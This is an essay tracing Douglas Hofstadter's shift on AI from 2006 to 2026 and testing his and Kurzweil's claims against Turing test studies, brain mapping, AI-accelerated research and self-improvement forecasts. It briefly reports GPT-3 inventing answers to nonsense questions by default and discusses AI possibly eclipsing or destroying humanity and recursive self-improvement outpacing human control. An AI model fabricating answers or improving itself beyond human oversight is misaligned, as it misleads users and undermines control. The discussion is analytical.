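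The questions were a clever test, but they measured both whether GPT-3 could recognize nonsense and whether it would answer by default. A model trained to continue text will tend to follow a question with an answer, because that is what usually comes next. Other users found that when they told GPT-3 beforehand that some questions would be nonsense, it often identified them. So GPT-3's answer about the walking record showed that it would make things up by default, which was an important fault, but not that it was unable to tell sense from nonsense.

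In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled an email discussion from those months. He was mostly struck by what GPT-3 could do, while Hofstadter and three other participants were more struck by its blunders.

### The interview of June 2023

A year later he sounded very different in an interview released on 29 June 2023 by the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, whose partner had been a friend of Hofstadter's since 1975. Kim's *Doug Hofstadter* records that he had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error would ruin a program, and that he thought of AI as the art of making rigid systems behave fluidly. He had expected it to take hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind appeared, and even then he had imagined machines gradually approaching the human level from below. He had accepted in principle that they could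 rival people, but he had never pictured it happening.

Then AI began to reach goals he had thought unreachable, among which he listed chess, Go, translation, intelligible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. He told Kim that it was traumatic to have his core beliefs collapse, and that he felt the whole human race would soon be eclipsed. When people asked what he meant by "soon", part of him answered five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. He was admitting ignorance more than making a forecast, but he could no longer rule out that it would happen in the near future.

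Hofstadter thought the systems of 2023 still made too many mistakes for him to call them more intelligent than people. He mentioned a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. But he expected the mistakes to become rarer and the machines to become far more intelligent than people, perhaps very soon. He thought it conceivable that they would destroy humanity. Even if they did not, he expected people to understand them only about as well as cockroaches understand people. He said he could perhaps have accepted a handover to such successors if it had taken hundreds of years, but not one that took only a few. He thought about this every day, and it depressed him more than anything had in a very long time.

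Hofstadter also drew on his own earlier work to argue to Kim that these systems might already be thinking. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing random routes through a network of syntax and filling the slots with random words. Some of the results sounded meaningful, but he decided that the program's words, unlike his own, did not correspond to anything in the world. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he argued more generally that symbols acquire meaning when they correspond to real things systematically and consistently.

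He said the new systems often meet that standard. They still produced nonsense at times, but much of what they wrote was coherent, so he felt he had to say their words had meaning. He then reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knows how far along it we are.

Two steps in Hofstadter's argument need more support than he gave in the interview. A railway timetable also corresponds systematically to the world, and nobody supposes that it thinks. Hofstadter would presumably answer that an LLM, unlike a timetable, keeps up the correspondence in new sentences on almost any subject. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend on the LLM's flexibility, because tracking the world is not enough to show that something thinks.

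The step from thinking to consciousness depends on his long-held belief that the two go together. He defended that belief in July to the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks, saying that consciousness comes in degrees, and that a dog has more of it than a bee and a person more than a dog. Someone who believes that a machine could think without feeling anything will not accept this last step.

Hofstadter also gave Brooks a reason more directly related to his own research. He said that two years earlier AI could not reliably draw analogies, such as hearing a lame excuse and thinking of sour grapes, but that it was now doing so all the time. This was a large concession from him, because he had spent decades using other methods to try to build this ability into programs.

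### The surprise about feed-forward networks

When a listener asked how LLMs had affected his view of human creativity, Hofstadter said he was completely surprised that deep thinking could come out of feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction. He said this still did not make sense to him, which he put down to his own naivety.

Hofstadter was surprised because he holds that a self is a strange loop, and a network without loops was one of the last places he would have expected to find anything like a mind. Although simpler in architecture than a brain, the network did much of what a brain does, a possibility he had ruled out in 2002.

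Hofstadter's description of the machinery was accurate for a single step but incomplete for a whole answer. To choose the next word, an LLM passes signals once through its layers in order. It then adds that word to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text. A model with 100 layers that writes an answer of 1,000 words can therefore carry out up to 100,000 layer steps in sequence, each able to depend on earlier ones. This loop is narrow because only the chosen word returns from the top of the network to the bottom, whereas the brain has feedback connections almost everywhere. A person who thinks by writing notes and rereading them uses a similar loop. LLMs therefore suggest that thinking can work with far less feedback than Hofstadter had supposed, though they do not show that it can work without loops.

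Hofstadter told Kim that perhaps the human mind is not as mysterious or "impenetrably complex" as he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *I Am a Strange Loop*, a conclusion he had been dreading. He felt diminished, and it almost seemed to him that people deserved to be eclipsed, since they constantly forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves.

He need not have drawn that conclusion, since LLMs may get much of their complexity from the human writing they learn from. Even a network with a simple design contains billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody fully understands what they do together. The success of LLMs shows that the method for building such a system can be simple, but not that the resulting system is simple.

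### The essays in *The Atlantic*

Hofstadter also published three essays in *The Atlantic* between 22 June and the end of July 2023, and a reader who saw only those could have thought he had not changed his mind. In *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University*, Hofstadter (2023) wrote with horror about an email that encouraged Indiana University's staff and students to draft syllabuses and letters with chatbots. He called chatbots a grave menace to society, but wrote that, as far as he could tell, they had understood nothing of what they had ingested, at least not "in the way that an intelligent human being would". The essay came out a week before the interview in which he credited chatbots with ideas.

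The second essay appeared on 8 July. According to Hofstadter (2023), a reader named Sami Al-Suwailem wanted to post the story of how *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came about without troubling him for it. Al-Suwailem asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write a page called "Why Did I Write GEB?" and sent Hofstadter the result for approval. The page was in the first person and began with a young student fascinated by deep connections between seemingly unrelated fields.

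Hofstadter's own account of how the book came about is much odder than GPT-4's. He told Kim that it grew out of a 32-page letter he wrote to a friend in one sitting in a Colorado library. He brought in Bach because he had typed the word "fugue" above a dialogue on a whim, and Escher because his father thought the draft needed more pictures. GPT-4's version could have been about almost any author of a book on several subjects. Hofstadter called it "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him as saying that it had "zero authenticity". He worried more about reliability. He thought that people will lose their grip on truth if they come to treat systems whose only access to the world is text as authorities on it.

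His third essay, *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late* in The Atlantic, was also about translation. He still mentioned egregious errors, but unlike in 2018, he was mainly afraid that the programs would work. He worried that if a phone could speak perfect Mandarin in its owner's voice, few people would spend years learning the language, and the rest would lose what the struggle gives a learner. He compared relying on such a phone to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter. He had written messages of condolence in Italian to a dead friend's family, and he thought that a machine translation of English messages would have been a fake version of himself.

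Most of this is compatible with the interview. A system can be unreliable, write badly in another person's voice and discourage language learning, and still become more intelligent than people. Hofstadter also expressed his fear at the start of the translation essay, where he called the singularity the "scariest aspect" of AI.

The statements do conflict about what goes on inside the machines. In the translation essay he wrote that they have "no inner life of their own", while he was telling Kim and Brooks that they might have some degree of consciousness. The essay names ChatGPT alongside Google Translate and DeepL, so he was not writing only about simple translation software. He also spoke to Brooks in the same month, so the order of events can't explain the difference. Most likely he had not made up his mind, because his theory gave him reason to grant the machines some consciousness but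 he sensed no one behind their prose.

### What he said in 2025

Hofstadter was still afraid of AI two years later. In June 2025 the science writer John Horgan asked him by email whether he took the singularity seriously, and he answered that it is "very possible" (Horgan, 2025, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). Hofstadter said he was not sure and could give no time frame, but that humanity might end up like cockroaches or amoebas beside successors it had created. Horgan also asked whether ChatGPT still scared him, as he had told Brooks. Hofstadter replied that all of today's AI did, and compared humanity to a driver who enters thickening fog and speeds up for fun.

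Hofstadter described an essay he had written in about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?". In it, he asked whether the intelligent machines that come after us, which Moravec called our "mind children", would count as "us" the way our biological descendants do. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and now he wondered whether it should be 2033.

The gap between the present and the date in the title had shrunk from 500 years to about 100 and then to eight. The dates were not forecasts, and Hofstadter was unsure even of the year in which he wrote the essay. But he made the first cut in the 1990s, before the Stanford summit and long before LLMs, so his move to a nearer date did not begin with ChatGPT.

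A few weeks after Horgan's interview, the AI critic Gary Marcus published a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that LLMs were becoming conscious. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* dates its publication to 9 July 2025. In the letter, as reproduced in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter said he had received dozens of such emails, full of excited talk about recursion. He found nothing in the machine-written passages that resembled genuine thinking, and took them for rehashed science fiction about conscious robots. He warned the reader about the Eliza effect, the tendency to believe a program understands because its words sound human, named after a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

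In the letter, Hofstadter judged only a particular kind of text. A model trained on thousands of stories about conscious robots can produce another one whether or not it has any thoughts. Some of Marcus's readers were relieved and took the letter more broadly, as a return to good sense after 2023.

He did, however, set a stricter standard than he had in 2023. He now wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. In his argument to Kim, he had required only that words track the world coherently. By the newer standard, an LLM without a body could be brilliant and still not be an "I".

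Hofstadter does not seem to have replaced these statements with a later one. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) described him in September 2026 as stunned by LLMs and apparently depressed about AI, but still linked to the July 2023 essay on translation.

### A reversal, or an old fear with a new date

Hofstadter's statements in 2023 support the view that he reversed himself. He said that everything he used to believe was being overturned, and that he had once thought human-level AI so remote that he wasn't worried about it. But his recollection seems oversimplified. He had held symposia on the subject, told interviewers in 2007 that it gave him the creeps, and told Google's researchers in 2014 that he was terrified, while publicly doubting that human-level AI was near.

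Hofstadter had long held this fear, and he still believed that machines could in principle think and still wished that they would not. His timescale changed most visibly, from centuries to possibly a few years. That change alone would make him worry daily about something that had once seemed distant.

Hofstadter also changed his view of what a thinking machine would need. In 2002 he expected it to need something like the brain's complexity, but in 2023 he suspected that it did not. He had tied his respect for human beings to the earlier expectation, so doubting it also weakened that respect. A shorter timescale alone would have given him reason to be frightened, but not to feel "extremely inferior", as he told Kim he did.

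## The points in dispute and the evidence since 2006

Hofstadter's change of mind does not by itself show that Kurzweil was right. In 2006 they disagreed about several points that people can now check separately and one that people cannot settle by measurement.

### Dating human-level AI from computing trends

In the summit's press release, which Yudkowsky posted, Kurzweil said he had used his models to forecast technological change successfully for more than 25 years. Two of his forecasts for later hardware were too early. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by 2010. Japan's K computer reached that speed in late 2011. He also expected a thousand dollars to buy that speed by 2020. The second forecast missed by much more. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $699 that year performed about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations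 per second at standard precision, so a thousand dollars bought less than a two-hundredth of the speed he had forecast. Closing that gap would take nearly eight doublings, or about eight years if computing power doubles yearly and about sixteen if it doubles every two years.

Programs could converse convincingly before the cheap hardware arrived, because companies ran their models in large data centres. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then pick the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent of the time with the same instructions. UC San Diego, the researchers' university, noted that the models did much worse without a persona.

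A score of 73 per cent means that judges took the program for a human more often than they did the real people, so they were partly relying on a mistaken idea of how people write. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA scored 23 per cent in these tests and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, scored 21, so a five-minute test evidently does not rank programs by intelligence.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave judges more time. In May 2026 they ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English, and they had it write its own instructions to reduce the experimenters' influence on its performance. At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

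That result is at chance level, but 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate ability to tell the two apart. The 95 per cent confidence interval includes an accuracy of about two-thirds. The judges also questioned less thoroughly than the length of the games suggests, since each asked roughly five questions while answering someone else's in the same session. Many took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, and judgements made on such grounds were wrong more often than right. Judges who tested for known weaknesses of language models did better.

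The main objection to all such Turing test results is that the rules are too easy. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. However, they tested GPT-4, which is several generations old.

Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor could settle the matter on terms that both men accepted in advance. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes rules that require at least three trials, each with two-hour interviews of every candidate and a vote by the judges. As of October 2025, forecasters at Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) expected an AI to pass a similarly strict test in May 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted. By the looser standard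 of the published experiments, his forecast came true about four years early.

An accurate date does not show that the method behind it was sound. Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but it came from training networks on text. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best models' scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Nobody could have predicted it from a chart of computing prices. The change is a shift in the slope of a roughly straight line, so stretching the axes does not move it, unlike the knee that Hofstadter objected to.

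Computing trends did help Kurzweil predict that enormous amounts of computation would be available in the 2020s to anyone who found a good use for them. He was lucky, or showed good judgement, in estimating how soon someone would find one.

Passing the Turing test is also much easier than replacing people at work. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says the popular version of the test "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), panellists forecast when AI would meet a far broader standard. The AI had to be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

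The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that most of the panel doesn't agree this century. Including it gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and an even chance some years later.

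If AI lagged in a single occupation, that would be enough to delay this milestone for decades, so a forecaster can expect it in 2050 and still think that AI will transform science in 2028. But the panel may have been too cautious. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, some model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

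### How close uploading is

Kurzweil's predictions about the brain have been much less accurate. He predicted models of every region of the human brain by the mid-2020s, and nobody has them. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In mammals, only parts of the brain have been mapped. The largest map that the MICrONS project published in 2025 covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells.

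To make such maps, researchers cut a dead brain into thousands of very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's errors. This method is very different from the one Kurzweil described, in which robots would send back data from inside a living person's blood vessels.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a working simulation, published in *Nature* in 2024. They treated more than 125,000 neurons as copies of one simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The map determined which units were connected, and how strongly. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved. It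 also reproduced part of the circuit that a fly uses to groom its antennae.

This success counts somewhat against Hofstadter's complaint that Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain without understanding it. Shiu's team left out most of what is known about neurons, including their shapes and the effects of hormones, yet the wiring alone predicted some behaviour. But that behaviour consisted of fixed reflexes, and the simulated fly doesn't learn. Nor does anything in it correspond to an individual fly's experiences, and a person hoping to be uploaded would most want to keep their own.

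Kurzweil's method of extrapolating from past growth would put a full map of a human brain early in the twenty-second century. From the worm to the fly, the largest fully mapped adult brain grew 460-fold in 38 years, doubling every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which is another 19 doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate at which Kurzweil said brain scanning was improving, the map would arrive in the early 2040s. Two points make a very poor trend line, and AI might speed up the tracing a great deal. Still, the slower estimate is later than Kurzweil's 2030s and sooner than the "centuries, at least" that Hofstadter suggested in 2007.

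A better test than counting neurons would be to train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain and see whether a simulation built from the map avoids the smell too. If it did, researchers would know that a map can capture a memory, and could then ask how much detail larger brains require. If it failed, they would have to find out what was missing. Failure is a real possibility, because biologists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still cannot reproduce its full behaviour from it.

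### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better machines, and AI companies now measure how much of that work their own systems do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave success rates for the tasks that its researchers hand to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks also changed over that period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

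Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In interviews, OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

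The parts that people still do limit the overall gain. Suppose machines did 46 per cent of all research work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed. The work would take 54 per cent as long, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's 46 per cent is a share of delegated tasks, not of all research. If machines did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, however capable the machines became. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), predicts that the least automatable tasks will become the bottleneck and names computing power as another limit. At the time of that report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

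METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence than task counts on whether AI research has sped up. It is based on an 11-week investigation with access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment.

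Even a real doubling in the pace of AI development would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. Suppose a new generation of AI used to take twelve months. If AI assistance doubles the pace once, later generations take six months each (12, 6, 6, 6). In an explosion, each generation speeds up work on the next, so the intervals keep shrinking (12, 6, 3, 1½). Both sequences start with the same doubling, so measuring it cannot show which one is under way.

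METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves itself without needing people, less than a year away. Extrapolating from the first doubling assumes that the second sequence is the real one, though he is right that nobody has found the limit. METR was more restrained in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

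Repeating METR's measurement every few months would show which sequence is happening. If the pace rises from two times the old rate to four and then eight, while staff and computing grow no faster than before, Good's mechanism is working. If it stays near two, AI has become a very good research tool. Kurzweil's account of accelerating progress has more support here than it had in 2006, when AI contributed almost nothing to its own design, but his claim that the acceleration will continue is still a forecast.

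### Self-reference and analogy

Hofstadter was surprised that thinking could come out of feed-forward networks, which raised the possibility that he had spent decades studying the wrong ingredients. Aaronson argued in September 2026 that self-reference was the wrong ingredient as far as intelligence is concerned. AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and engineers did not have to build self-reference into them. The models can talk about themselves and about Gödel's theorem because of the same general training that lets them talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

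Aaronson thinks a different old idea has prevailed: that intelligence is largely prediction, and prediction is a kind of compression. A program that predicts a text well can store it in little space, because it needs to record only where its predictions fail. To predict well, it has to find regularities in the text, many of which come from regularities in the world.

A follower of Hofstadter could reply that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never required anyone to engineer a strange loop, and that one might emerge in training. Aaronson mentions this reply and asks whether anyone who hadn't grown up with the book would find it useful. His doubt is reasonable, since a theory that fits any machine after the fact explains little. But the reply can be made precise enough to test, because if a model contains a strange loop, its representation of itself should affect what it does.

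Asking a model about its inner workings doesn't reliably test its self-knowledge, because it may invent a plausible answer, as people also do. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test whose answers he could check. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, inserted it into a model's network during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's best models, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. So some information about the network's own state reached its answers, though unreliably. This falls far short of showing a self, but evidence of this kind could eventually show that a model has a strange loop, or that models can be capable without one.

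Whether AI can draw analogies is harder to judge. Hofstadter told Brooks in 2023 that AI was drawing them all the time, but Melanie Mitchell, his former student, is not convinced. In March 2026 she told Riley that coping with novelty takes something like a model of the world, that analogy is very much part of this, and that she did not think LLMs had that capacity yet (*Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026) reports that she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and that she thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a caution, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners.

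Mitchell had already shown what a more careful test looks like, using the letter puzzles from Hofstadter's laboratory. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models such puzzles in shuffled alphabets. If *abc* changes to *abd*, then in an alphabet that begins x, l, k, w, the string *xlk* should change to *xlw*. People coped with the shuffled alphabets, but the models did much worse than they had with the ordinary one. The order should have made little difference to a system that had grasped the idea of "next letter", so the drop suggested that the models were relying on familiar patterns. Those models are long out of date, and their failure is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The same kind of test, with new puzzles that are not in any training text, would still be a fair way to decide whether Hofstadter or Mitchell is right about analogy.

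Mitchell's position also supports Hofstadter's 2006 view less than it may seem to. If AI is an alien intelligence, then intelligence can work without the human mechanisms he studied. Her position would support his view only if the alien mechanisms had a limit that analogy-making would overcome. AI's range of abilities has grown so quickly that anyone who expects such a limit should now say where it lies.

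### Whether succession would be a loss

Even if all of Kurzweil's forecasts had come true on schedule, he and the Hofstadter of 2006 would still disagree about whether humanity had survived. Further tests of the machines' abilities could not settle the disagreement, because Hofstadter's question about who would count as "we" is partly about what people value and partly about what the successors would be like inside.

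Capability tests also can't show whether a machine has experiences. If two machines gave identical answers to every question but only one had experiences, every benchmark would score them equally, yet it would matter enormously which one replaced humanity. Aaronson dismisses self-reference as an ingredient of intelligence, but he writes that, for all anyone knows, Hofstadter could be right that it has something to do with consciousness.

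Even if someone established that the successors were conscious, people would still have to decide what they were willing to give up. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a smaller judgement of this kind about AI's effects on the United States over the next twenty years. Among the experts, 57.5 per cent expected a positive effect overall, while 68.4 per cent expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter must have thought the benefits outweighed that loss. Other people could accept both predictions and still judge the overall effect to be negative.

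People can still make progress by arguing, because they can learn what their own views commit them to. Someone was always going to succeed everyone alive in 2006, and few people regard that as a tragedy, so anyone who objects to machine successors has to identify what is worse about them. Hofstadter told Kim that he could perhaps have accepted a handover that took hundreds of years. If so, much of his objection is to the speed, and to what it would do to people alive now and to the skills and works they care about. Someone who objects to machines as such would find a slow handover just as bad.

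The speed is partly a matter of choice. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". It also said it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely.
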